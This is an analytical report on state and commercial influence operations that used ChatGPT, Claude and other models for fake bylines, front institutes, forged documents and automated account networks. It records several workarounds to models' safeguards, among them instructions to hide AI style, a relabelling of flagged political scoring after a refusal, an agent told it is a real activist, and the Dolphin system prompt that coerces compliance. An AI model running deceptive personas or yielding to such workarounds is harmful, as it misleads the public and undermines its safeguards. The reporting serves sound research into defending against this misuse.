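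Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the main advances in other areas. Operators had become more successful at building software to support their work, and more of them were using AI-generated narration to talk about contentious political subjects. The group found its example of synthetic audio while monitoring the open internet, and did not identify the model used. "Operation Overload", a pro-Russian campaign, took real news videos and added a montage with a false message, narrated in what sounded like the original journalist's voice. Google suspected voice cloning because the match was so close.

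Operation Overload had long made fake videos that used the branding of news organisations. Cloning a journalist's voice improved this technique, much as generating comments improved the older practice of hiring people to write them. Someone still had to find a suitable report, decide what the journalist should appear to say, and join the pieces together.

In November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described threat actors as moving "beyond basic prompting" to autonomous frameworks in which several AI agents work together. This description covers threat actors in general, including hackers, so it is not evidence that the people ordering batches of comments have made the same move.

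### Stored instructions

Some operators, however, appear to have stopped writing a fresh prompt for each batch. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that influence operations were increasingly keeping their instructions in files that the model could read every time. Some reused the same statements of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Others kept lists of banned words, kept shared files of approved sources, or used custom software that called Claude in fixed batches.

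LKM Company, a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites, specified the same output format in all its prompts, so its system could generate articles and publish them automatically. More than 250 fake accounts on X then commented on and amplified the sites' material. In Fish Food, Rybar's main user chose an article and asked for comments on it, whereas LKM put much of its editorial work into a template that it reused for each story.

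When instructions are stored in files, someone has to decide in advance what the files should contain, but the employee who produces the day's comments need not know the reasons behind the instructions or be especially good at prompting. Anthropic found that people producing content with this kind of central set-up did not have to coordinate or even know one another. One operator was preparing a course to teach the method to others.

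## False journalists, false institutes and placed articles

Readers give more weight to an article in an established newspaper than to a comment from an unknown account, because they assume that an editor chose the article and knows who wrote it. Some influence operations therefore seek placed articles, which are articles they get published in outlets they do not control. They may also set up a front organisation, such as a research institute, whose name gives authors an affiliation and whose reports others can cite.

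To place an article, an operation has to get it past an editor. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, points out that newsrooms put a lot of effort into checking facts but largely assume that contributors are who they claim to be. A language model can help an operation exploit that assumption by drafting the article, the author's biography and the email to the editor. The operation still needs the outlet to publish the article, because a model can't supply the outlet's reputation.

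OpenAI published four cases of this kind in 2026. The operators all used ChatGPT, but for such different parts of the work that "AI-enabled" is a poor description of the group.

### No Bell

After a lead from Meta, OpenAI found a ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, whose user was producing articles and social media posts about politics in sub-Saharan Africa. OpenAI named the operation "No Bell". One article argued that the president of Angola deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the point was to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

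The user mostly prompted in English and had ChatGPT write long commentary pieces. Occasionally they pasted instructions in Russian that they attributed to their manager, including edits and detailed feedback on particular articles. Two people therefore read at least some of the articles before the operation sent them out. By contrast, the comments that Rybar's main user generated were posted exactly as the model wrote them. The difference makes sense because a clumsy comment does an operation almost no harm, while a clumsy article may permanently discourage an editor from working with the author.

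Most of the output praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States, but some of it covered African issues. The user asked for material on court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya. The operation's articles accused the German arms maker Rheinmetall of using a South African subsidiary to get round export controls, and another article accused Western leaders of aiming disinformation at South Africa.

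Many of the long pieces appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway and worked for an "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI searched Norway's national research archive and the university's library and found no trace of him. A photograph said to show Godsin also appeared on a Russian networking site for lawyers, where it belonged to a law student in St Petersburg. Godsin's byline was on 53 articles. An editor who searched for his name but not his thesis would have found a productive commentator, so each placed article made the next one easier to place.

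The operators tried to hide the model's role. The user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes told it to leave out em-dashes. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, somebody later removed the em-dashes, leaving garbled sentences. Whoever did it evidently didn't reread the result, so the manager checked only some articles closely.

No Bell also supplied posts to Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. "Kenya Watchtower" was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operation bought an existing Page from a supplier. The user relied partly on Google's Gemini for pictures, asking ChatGPT to write image prompts for it and, once, to alter an image that Gemini had apparently made.

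ChatGPT did most of the drafting in the part of No Bell that OpenAI could see, but it may not have written all the Godsin articles. OpenAI matched some of the published articles to the account and counted others by their byline, and a different writer or model could have produced some of those counted by byline.

### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute looked far bigger than No Bell. Its website had a long list of experts, a large body of research and its own index of national sovereignty. OpenAI said its models had written none of the articles on the site.

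The operators used ChatGPT mainly for advertising. They prompted in Russian, asked for posts mostly in English, and told the model to hide linguistic clues that they were Russian. Accounts with the institute's name and logo published some of the posts. Others came from accounts that looked like they belonged to ordinary people but did little except share the institute's articles. The operators also generated replies to real Substack users on a range of subjects, usually asking them to follow the institute's channel.

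Most of the research on the site was real, but other people had written it. OpenAI sampled 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 had come from elsewhere on the internet. Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford University, had written one about the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor, but the institute credited it to a professor at Nottingham. An article on migration from the Migration Policy Institute appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science.

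OpenAI interpreted the false credits as an attempt to obscure where the articles came from. Howell's credit may instead have been a mistake, because one of the real authors was called Kate Hooper, and somebody looking for a photograph could have confused the two. After OpenAI published its findings, the site changed the credit to Hooper, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

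At least one of the site's credits was correct. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, had written the article it attributed to her, but for a different institution. She told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with the institute. A reader who checked the byline would have found it accurate and might have trusted the institute as a result. The list of experts also included Noam Chomsky, Francis Fukuyama and at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute.

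Copying was arguably better than generating for this purpose, because it was quick, the scholarship was sound, and the authors had careers that anyone could look up. The institute needed original writing only for its political material, such as reports that used the sovereignty index to compare countries. The index favoured Russia, and the reports on France, Germany and the European Union were closer to polemic than research.

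AI may have played a larger part in that writing than OpenAI's records show. One article on Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and the German parties concerned were known as the traffic-light coalition, so the text was very likely a machine translation of a Slavic original. OpenAI could rule out only its own models as the source.

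The two operators whose work OpenAI described in most detail also did work beyond the institute. One generated German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. The other made logos for about a dozen channels and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of their posts. A channel posing as an American outlet promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". ChatGPT, which writes fluent English, probably did not produce that phrase, so the operators apparently did not always use it.

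A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine whether these people knew about the operators in Russia or how they were connected to them.

### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 invented seven freelance writers, rather than an institute, and sent their articles to existing outlets. Most of the writers were supposedly American, including Ervin B. Hoskins and Sophia Gonzalez, while Noah Lamington supposedly lived in New Zealand.

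Mina describes how the operators prepared a submission. They gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to assess the draft against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions, which the operators could accept or reject. They then asked it for a covering email to the editor. A person at the outlet decided whether to publish the submission.

The operators also had ChatGPT write a professional biography for "Michael Harrison", who had accounts on Medium, X and Facebook. Hoskins had accounts on four platforms, where transparency information pointed to Iran. An editor who searched for either name would have found earlier articles and several profiles that seemed to confirm one another. A more thorough search might have raised doubts about Harrison. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), his name had already come up in March, when Meta stopped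 an Iranian campaign.

Even so, outlets kept running the network's articles. Antoniuk reports that they published or republished almost 100, and that the first one OpenAI found dated from July 2025 and the last from October 2026. Most were about the war between the United States and Iran, and they appeared more often after the war began. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists* (2026) named several of the outlets. Lamington wrote about a revolt in the Israeli parliament for International Policy Digest, while "Ericka Feusier" covered insecurity in Iraq and unemployment in America for sites including Eurasia Review and Common Dreams.

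Editorial review of the articles varied by outlet. Hoskins posted in the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before they appear. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers, according to an NBC News count cited by NPR, and later took down their author pages.

Mina cites a *Washington Post* investigation into one Hoskins column, which a Florida weekly called the *Port St. Joe Star* had printed. The column came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, thought the piece thoughtful and suitable for his readers, and he did not check the author's identity because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice said that it had not known who Hoskins was either, and it tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. Those rules address only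 part of the problem, because a fictitious author can also submit articles written by a person.

A person may have written much of the text in the articles. The operators gave ChatGPT English drafts of unclear origin. Someone with decent English could have written them, or the operators could have used translation software or another company's model. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support headlines that called the results "AI articles". ChatGPT clearly revised the articles, wrote the pitches, and generated the operation's separate batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

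OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for a client, but could not identify the firm. The care over submission guidelines would fit this, since a contractor can easily show a client a published article.

### Dark Clark

In the Russian operation that OpenAI exposed on the same day, ChatGPT contributed even less to what the public read. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign material. They mostly had ChatGPT write reports to an unknown superior.

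Those reports described the Social Research Center, a research platform that claimed to specialise in the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. It appeared to be led by "Mia Clark", a persona. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI thought the Russians ran the centre, rather than merely watching it, because they discussed its wage scales and whom to hire and fire. OpenAI called this the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted.

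Using Clark's name, the operators recruited researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work. The researchers, who apparently did not know their employers were in Russia, interviewed experts and wrote up the results. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many containing original research, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026).

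The operation's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, and studies of the Indian diaspora did not obviously serve it. They were probably most useful as a record of real work, which would make the centre more credible whenever the operators wanted to use it for something else. A language model could have written 60 plausible articles in an afternoon, but this part of the operation would have been the hardest to replace with one, because it relied on local employees who turned up to interviews and believed in what they were doing.

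The operators also used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings, though NPR describes this as a minority of the workload. In one fake clip, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, which circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz. Johnson notes that the Bolivian government denied this. ChatGPT generated at least part of the scripts, but somebody still had to record or synthesise the voices and circulate the clips.

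These fakes relied on the borrowed authority of an official or insider caught saying something in private, so they did not need the research centre's. The email behind the Peruvian school hoax worked in a similar way.

OpenAI did not establish which organisation was behind Dark Clark. The operators often asked ChatGPT about Politology, and they claimed credit for work that others had already linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Those claims are weak evidence because the operators claimed credit so freely. If Politology was involved, it had other ways to get articles published. Lautman cites an investigation by the journalism organisation Forbidden Stories and its partners, who found from leaked documents that Politology's operatives recruited journalists and paid local outlets to run stories.

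### How much of the published material AI wrote

The table puts the four cases in rough order of how much of their article-length material came from ChatGPT, with the most first.

| Case | Published material | ChatGPT's contribution | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Bell | Long articles on African news sites; posts on fake news Pages | Drafts of the long articles and posts that OpenAI traced to the account | A manager's edits; some of the images; possibly some of the articles under the Godsin byline |
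| Bogus Bylines | Almost 100 articles by invented journalists; batches of comments | Revisions to the articles; the comments | The English drafts, whose origin is unclear |
| International Burke Institute | Research and country reports on the website; promotional posts | The promotional posts that OpenAI traced, and none of the website's articles | Research copied from real scholars; political articles, some probably machine-translated |
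| Dark Clark | More than 60 articles from the research centre; forged documents and audio | Some of the forgeries and scripts | Mostly original research by staff who did not know their employer |

The table's order would change if every item were counted, because the Burke Institute's operators may well have generated more separate texts than No Bell's user did, since a promotional post takes seconds and a commentary article needs editing. Ranking by importance would change it again, because the promotional posts were only useful if the website behind them looked respectable. The order doesn't reflect success either, since OpenAI gave its highest rating for reach to Dark Clark, which is at the bottom of the table.

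The table gives only a minimum for AI's share, because the operators could have generated other text outside ChatGPT. OpenAI knew about No Bell's use of Gemini, for example, because the user mentioned it to ChatGPT. There is good evidence, though, that people did the original work for the copied research and the centre's interviews.

The copying and the hiring also suggest that these operations had no shortage of text. Both Russian institutes could have filled their sites with generated articles at almost no cost. The operators instead copied the work of real scholars or paid for new research, presumably because they wanted authority that would survive a quick check.

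### Whether AI was more than a shortcut

OpenAI said both October operations resembled pre-AI operations, except that AI made some of the work easier. It compared the Iranian writers to "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist from a 2017 Russian campaign, and the Latin American centre to the fake Russian news outlet of 2020.

Darren Linvill, a co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, much as other people do. He thought the Iranians had got more out of it, because AI had helped them write text that read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. A few years earlier, he said, an operation like theirs "would have struggled a lot more with" that.

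OpenAI and Linvill disagree less than these summaries suggest. OpenAI was describing how the operations were organised, and The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI, too, credited AI with making operators more fluent and better at editing. It is still unclear how much ChatGPT helped the Iranians get published.

Generative AI plausibly made a difference. The operators mainly prompted in Persian but wrote for English-language editors, who see many submissions and can reject one for awkward prose without wondering who sent it. The operators also adapted articles to the rules of individual outlets, which is tedious even for a native speaker. Doing this for more than a year under seven names would once have required someone with very good English and a lot of patience.

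But the operators already had English drafts when they came to ChatGPT. Some of the publications are also poor evidence of quality, because nobody at Daily Kos had to approve the community posts, and a supplier the publisher trusted had backed the article in the *Port St. Joe Star*. Fluent English alone does not get an operation into independent outlets. The International Union of Virtual Media, the Iranian operation of 2024, also had long AI-written articles, but they appeared on a website linked to the operation. Bogus Bylines added believable freelancers and a pitch to the right editor, both tactics that long predate ChatGPT.

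Linvill was giving an expert's judgement, not a measurement. He is probably right that the Iranians would have found the work harder without AI, and he doesn't rule out that they would have managed some of it anyway. Comparing the drafts before and after ChatGPT's revisions, along with the editors' replies, would show how much difference the model made.

Their alternative was to hire a good English-speaking editor, who would have cost more than the model. A freelance editor would also have read every article and seen seven names on work from one client, and might eventually have asked whether Ervin B. Hoskins and the other named writers were real.

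## Planning, reporting and managing staff with a chatbot

Operators have also asked chatbots to help with an influence operation's internal writing, such as plans, instructions, progress reports and sales pitches. A progress report may include the number of staff, their targets and their tools, so it can reveal more about the operation than a fake comment, which rarely shows who ordered it.

Operators mostly ask chatbots for help with ordinary office work. Like Dark Clark's operators, the Iranians behind Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT to help with internal reports, as Antoniuk notes. Fraudsters also use chatbots this way. Workers at a romance scam in Cambodia, which OpenAI exposed in February 2026, used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to track the performance of departments such as "Lead Generation".

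### The "cyber special operations" reports

A ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement regularly asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert work against foreign adversaries and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. ChatGPT refused to help plan one such operation, against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister, but the user later asked it to edit a report on that operation.

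According to one report, 300 operators in the user's province were working on Chinese and foreign platforms. Other reports mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. OpenAI put the national total at "at least hundreds", without extrapolating from the provincial figure. According to the user, these teams ran thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat and on more than 300 foreign platforms. They had published millions of posts on the Chinese networks and tens of thousands on the foreign ones.

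The user listed over 100 tactics at different times. Some were standard, such as flooding a critical conversation with irrelevant posts. Others misused the platforms' rules, with operators filing false complaints about dissidents' accounts and sometimes attaching AI-generated screenshots as evidence.

Much of the work took place offline. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, then shared photos of them online as if someone else had put up the posters. In another case, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, who apparently lived in the US, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. Operators also forged documents from a US county court to get a platform to remove content, though a Chinese official conceded that they had not followed through.

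The user described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork, mostly through open-weight models on local machines. One monthly report named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images and is not generative. In OpenAI's summary, the province's teams had "experimented with" these models, which is a weaker claim than that they relied on them every day.

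### What OpenAI could match and what it could not

The best match was a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which the user said the campaign against Takaichi had launched. OpenAI found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October 2025, alongside memes accusing her of far-right connections. In November, a more idiomatic version of the phrase appeared with the same memes. One YouTube channel used both versions for the same video, as if somebody had corrected the operators' Japanese. Few people used the hashtag, so an outsider was unlikely to have come across it and claimed it as their own.

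The match with a false obituary is weaker evidence. The user described a campaign to harass the dissident Jie Lijian by pretending he had died, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Both did spread in August 2023, and OpenAI found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that posted an obituary that month. But Voice of America's Chinese service had reported the hoax in October 2023, so anyone could have read about it and claimed credit. OpenAI did not attribute the X account to a specific operation.

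OpenAI could sometimes confirm a reported result but not its cause. The user said operators had provoked another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X, filed thousands of complaints about his replies, and created dozens of accounts that looked like his. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name returned the imitation accounts instead. Only X could establish whether the complaints had been sent and whether they had led to the restriction.

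One X account linked some of these campaigns. It used the Takaichi hashtag in November 2025, and its only earlier activity was in January 2025, when it replied nine times to a post by Li Ying, insulting him and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. This is consistent with the user's description of one effort with many targets, although a contractor serving several clients could produce the same pattern.

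OpenAI had no way to check the visits by fake officials, the posters, the private messages or the staffing, and the figure of 300 operators comes only from the user. In 2023, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of running fake accounts and hacking into dissidents' livestreams. That makes the general description more believable but doesn't confirm any of the new details.

The same is true of most of what the user wrote about AI. None of the matched content appeared to have come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the campaign probably used an image model, but it is unclear which one or how much work it saved.

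### Sneer Review

OpenAI had found a smaller set of Chinese internal documents in June 2025, in an operation it called "Sneer Review". The operation's users generated comments in English and Chinese, and a few in Urdu, mainly for TikTok and X. One account would publish a post and others would reply to it. OpenAI named the operation after its campaign against "Reversed Front", a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. The users generated dozens of critical comments about the game, then an article claiming the game had faced widespread backlash.

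The operators also had ChatGPT draft a performance review describing how staff had set up and run the operation. The review covered timelines, the platforms they targeted and the upkeep of accounts, beginning with instructions to log into each account and check its activity. This level of detail suggests that the work was routine and left employees little discretion. The accounts' behaviour closely matched the procedures in the review. OpenAI did not report how many people did the work.

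It is also unclear who employed them. One user told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, a claim OpenAI could not verify. Another document was an essay on how members of public security organisations should cultivate self-discipline and follow Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law. A police employee would be more likely to be assigned such an essay than a propaganda official. The group may have included both, or the user may have been wrong or lying about their job.

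### Pitches to clients

Commercial operators have also used chatbots to market their services. OpenAI linked an operation called "High Five" to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The company's staff first had ChatGPT analyse posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies, then had it write comments of up to about ten words on each theme. Finally, they used it to prepare statistics and sales pitches about the campaign. The pitches mentioned five TikTok channels promoting President Marcos, and investigators found all five. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) mentions a Chinese operator that used ChatGPT to write marketing material about its work.

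Rybar's proposals were far more ambitious. The main user translated a list of services that included not only amplifiers and social media accounts but also a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa and paid articles in French-language media. The user also asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what OpenAI took to be an election interference team, apparently in Africa, which would recruit local agents and organise large events. Other prompts covered an information campaign about the Democratic Republic of Congo, how elections worked in Burundi and Cameroon, and an outline of a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame protests. The largest project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

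That sum would pay for almost 1.4 million social media posts at Musser's estimate of 44 cents for each post written by a person. The money was presumably meant for other things, such as the agents and events, on which a language model would save little.

OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals, though a company searching the internet could easily miss a small network of paid agents. There is also no evidence that anyone accepted the proposals.

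### Why staff exaggerate

Lyngaas reports in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that the law enforcement user treated ChatGPT "like a diary". The comparison conveys how much the user disclosed, but status reports, unlike diaries, normally go to a superior, and the people who write them may depend on them for a promotion, a bigger budget or another contract.

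Managers of influence operations have trouble checking what their staff report. It is hard to tell whether a comment changed a reader's mind, so staff report what they can count, and they control much of it. Sneer Review's users generated 220 comments to go with a video making a false sexual allegation against the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch. The TikTok version displayed 199 comments. A manager who took that total as a sign of public interest would mostly have been counting the staff's own comments.

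Targets can add to the problem. *'Engineering Human Souls'*, by pdjukes, describes leaked Russian documents that set quotas for each platform and counted the German campaign as a success if the far-right AfD polled at 20%. A parallel paper set the same figure for Marine Le Pen's National Rally in France. Parties rise and fall in the polls for many reasons, so staff could meet such a target without influencing any voters. They would still have a strong incentive to claim credit, as Dark Clark's operators did for events they had not caused.

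Superiors may prefer not to look closely at the reports they receive, because they have superiors of their own. Outsiders can make the problem worse by exaggerating the threat. A Lawfare podcast with Thomas Rid, a scholar who studied leaked documents about Doppelganger, raised the idea of a feedback loop in which believing that a threat is huge helps to make it significant. A contractor could cite alarmed news coverage to a client as evidence that the campaign was working.

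Staff sometimes report failures, however. The Chinese user recorded that within days platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi, and that few posts on Western platforms had drawn much response. Claims about effort are probably more reliable than claims about effect, because a superior can check them against the payroll. But someone who wants money for more staff may still inflate the headcount.

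### How much labour AI has replaced

If the figure of 300 operators is roughly right, the province still employed that many after its teams had begun trying out language models. AI had evidently not made the operations small or cheap. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI called them "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

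One reason is that writing was probably a small part of the job. At the 20 comments an hour that Cyber Front Z expected, 300 people could write 48,000 comments in an eight-hour day, and the user claimed only tens of thousands of posts on foreign platforms in total. The posts on Chinese networks would have taken much longer to write by hand. But even if a model had written every word, staff would still have had to register new accounts after each round of removals, watch dissidents, file complaints, and go out to put up posters.

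The models seem to have taken over some of the drafting, translation and reporting. None of the papers that OpenAI describes compares staffing before and after AI, so they cannot show how many jobs this saved. Without AI, the province might have hired more people, or kept the same 300 and published less.

Internal reports are also a biased sample, because they come from organisations with managers and employees. One person running a thousand automated accounts has no supervisor to update and no staff to review, and could have automated nearly all of the operation's labour without using a chatbot to edit internal reports.

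## Operations in which the model or software chose what accounts did

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the clearest example so far of a model choosing what accounts did, a commercial service that used Claude to direct more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. An operation with almost no staff would produce few internal reports, but it would still leave evidence in its posts, code and requests to a model.

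### A service that left the decisions to Claude

When one of the accounts came across someone else's post, Claude chose whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore it. Claude wrote any comments in the persona's voice and language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting images.

Anthropic's researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), said the operators kept the personas consistent by storing each one's attributes, past engagement and political themes in JSON, a text format that software can read and update. A model doesn't automatically retain what an account posted last week, so records like these help keep a persona's opinions the same over time.

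Human operators found clients in several countries and ran at least four campaigns, with separate messages for each client. Some messages promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others supported Albanian figures, or politicians and development projects in Kenya. The operators also gave each persona its political leanings and instructed the accounts in advance to answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm, so nobody had to handle them as they arose.

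Anthropic's summary doesn't mention anyone approving individual comments, but it describes systems of this kind as only semi-autonomous. An operator may have checked some of the output or stepped in when something broke. On the available evidence, the posting was fully automated, but people were involved in the selling and the politics.

The accounts "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts, though this could mean little more than liking a stranger's post. None of the content went viral, but that is weak evidence that the operation failed, because the operators wanted accounts that would promote fairly moderate views for a long time.

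### The same actor a year earlier

OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes a network that the company disrupted in early June 2024 and named partly for its frequent praise of Azerbaijan. The operators used OpenAI's API, which lets software send requests to a model. The models wrote biographies for personas, analysed posts and comments, and drafted and proofread replies in many languages. They also made images in the style of 1930s posters. The images typically drew no more than five reactions each.

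OpenAI found about 150 accounts on X and Facebook and suspected there were more. A few held short conversations with real people. One Turkish-language account defended Kemalism as a movement for peace and modernisation, and a real user replied that Atatürk would have taken back Mosul. OpenAI thought an operation of this size would once have needed a large team of trolls, which would have meant paying wages and risking leaks.

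OpenAI linked the two cases in October 2025 and said that Anthropic's detailed reporting had made the connection possible. The published descriptions are consistent with each other. Both operations replied to strangers on the same two platforms, flattered the UAE, and took up such a mixture of causes that they were most likely working for paying clients.

In 2024 the models analysed posts and drafted replies. The main difference in 2025 was that the model also decided whether to reply. This change may be smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI's description does not rule out that software was already choosing which posts to answer in 2024. There is also no clear sign that the network grew.

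It is hard to tell whether the later version worked better, because OpenAI and Anthropic measured different things. The most popular A2Z account that OpenAI found on X had 222 followers, and typical posts there got single-digit engagement. Anthropic counted the real accounts that the later network had interacted with.

A2Z depended heavily on its provider. After the ban, the accounts that OpenAI had identified stopped posting throughout the European, British and French election periods. An operation with its own writers could have kept posting by hand. Some of the accounts resumed in late August, and a few of their posts looked AI-generated but did not come from OpenAI's models.

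### Nine operations from September 2026

Few of the nine operations that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 left as much to the model. The table lists operations roughly in order, from those in which people approved and published the material to those in which software published it and no one is known to have approved each item.

| Operation | Claude's main work | Who approved the output | Who or what published it |
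|---|---|---|---|
| Russian state media | Articles, headlines and broadcast copy | Editors and other media staff | RT, Sputnik outlets and RIA Novosti |
| Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts and forged government documents | A Russian-speaking coordinator | A radio station, Telegram channels and local outlets |
| Three Iranian institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, personas and posts | Apparently the institutions' staff | Activists and paid channels |
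| UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Briefings, human-rights reports and UN testimony | One operator, working for UAE officials | A front organisation and about 300 paid-for accounts; who ran the accounts is unclear |
| Kenya | Batches of exactly 50 tweets | One operator | Fake accounts and local influencers, probably by copying and pasting |
| Iranian opposition in exile | Persian posts, profiles of people in Iran and chat messages | A committee for content; unclear for chat | The movement's own media, an automated Instagram system and a Telegram account |
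| Malaysia | Software to run accounts, rewritten news and false dossiers | Operators for the dossiers; nobody known for routine account activity | Software managing about 1,000 accounts, and a fake news site |
| LKM Company | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Nobody known | Software |
| Bangladesh | Fabricated headlines, stories and image prompts | Nobody known | A script that scheduled YouTube videos; livestreams on several platforms |

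In the first five operations, people supplied the subject and usually the argument, and Claude turned them into text. The Kenyan operator decided on the core messages before opening Claude, and used the same template to advertise retail brands.

In the Central African case, the coordinator also used Claude to manage the radio station's staff. Claude wrote criteria, some of them political, for scoring the articles that staff members wrote. The coordinator's side scored the articles, then asked Claude to recommend whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the coordinator gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring.

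The UAE operation still needed people to deliver some of its material. It planned for two named individuals to address the UN Human Rights Council, reading testimony that Claude had written. In its list of trends, Anthropic treats the testimony as delivered, but in the case study it says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience.

The exiles' operation was partly automated. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement, and found that at least four of those involved worked for the movement's media. They shared an AI agent called "Viktor", a model connected to tools and long-term memory files. It could produce content without a person directing each session. One user had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it that it was now that person, and used it for live political conversations with his contacts.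 Anthropic calls the Telegram account "AI-assisted", so a person may have sent the messages. Although the movement had automated much of the writing, it still had a committee to approve content and correctors who passed work to managers.

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company behind the Malaysian platform, gave each account a "warm-up" period in which it behaved normally before joining a campaign. The software also renewed the accounts' cookies and internet addresses to avoid detection. These procedures are fixed, so once Claude had written the code, the software could run them without using a model to choose what the accounts did.

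LKM's system published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and sometimes rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different readers. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic saw signs that a customer with a stake in the conflict had paid for some of the work, although the 318 articles about Congo were less than 4% of the total.

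The Bangladeshi operation had the smallest staff, a single operator. A program called "fake_news_3.py" prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 100 batches. The material was converted to audio and video, and a second script queued it on YouTube a month or more ahead. The operator, who wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", could schedule that far ahead because the stories were invented and didn't depend on current events.

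None of the nine cases clearly repeats the 2025 arrangement, in which a model looked at each post and chose what the account would do next. The exiles' chats come closest. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they aren't evidence of how common each arrangement is, but they show that operators could automate publication with fairly simple scripts.

### A reply network on X in 2024

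Accounts were already using language models to post automatically before either provider described this actor. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) traced at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times by September 2024. Much of the content was about sport, probably as camouflage, while the political posts generally favoured Donald Trump and other Republicans. Every post was a reply to a real user, which guaranteed some views for accounts with hardly any genuine followers. The accounts did not respond if the user answered.

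The best evidence of automation comes from the network's mistakes. In May 2024 one account told Senator Sherrod Brown that it was a language model trained by OpenAI and offered him more help. The next month the network switched to Dolphin, an open-weight model that its developer had tuned to refuse less. Dolphin's output often included notes on how it had followed its instructions, and the accounts posted those too, including one stating that the tweet did not mention Israel, "as specified in the instructions".

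Other posts mentioned saving kittens. Linvill and Warren traced these to a system prompt (standing instructions for a model) that Dolphin's developer had published. In it, the model is told that it and its mother will receive a $2,000 tip each time it obeys, and that a kitten will die each time it refuses. Probably nobody read these posts before they went out, since anyone who did would surely have deleted them.

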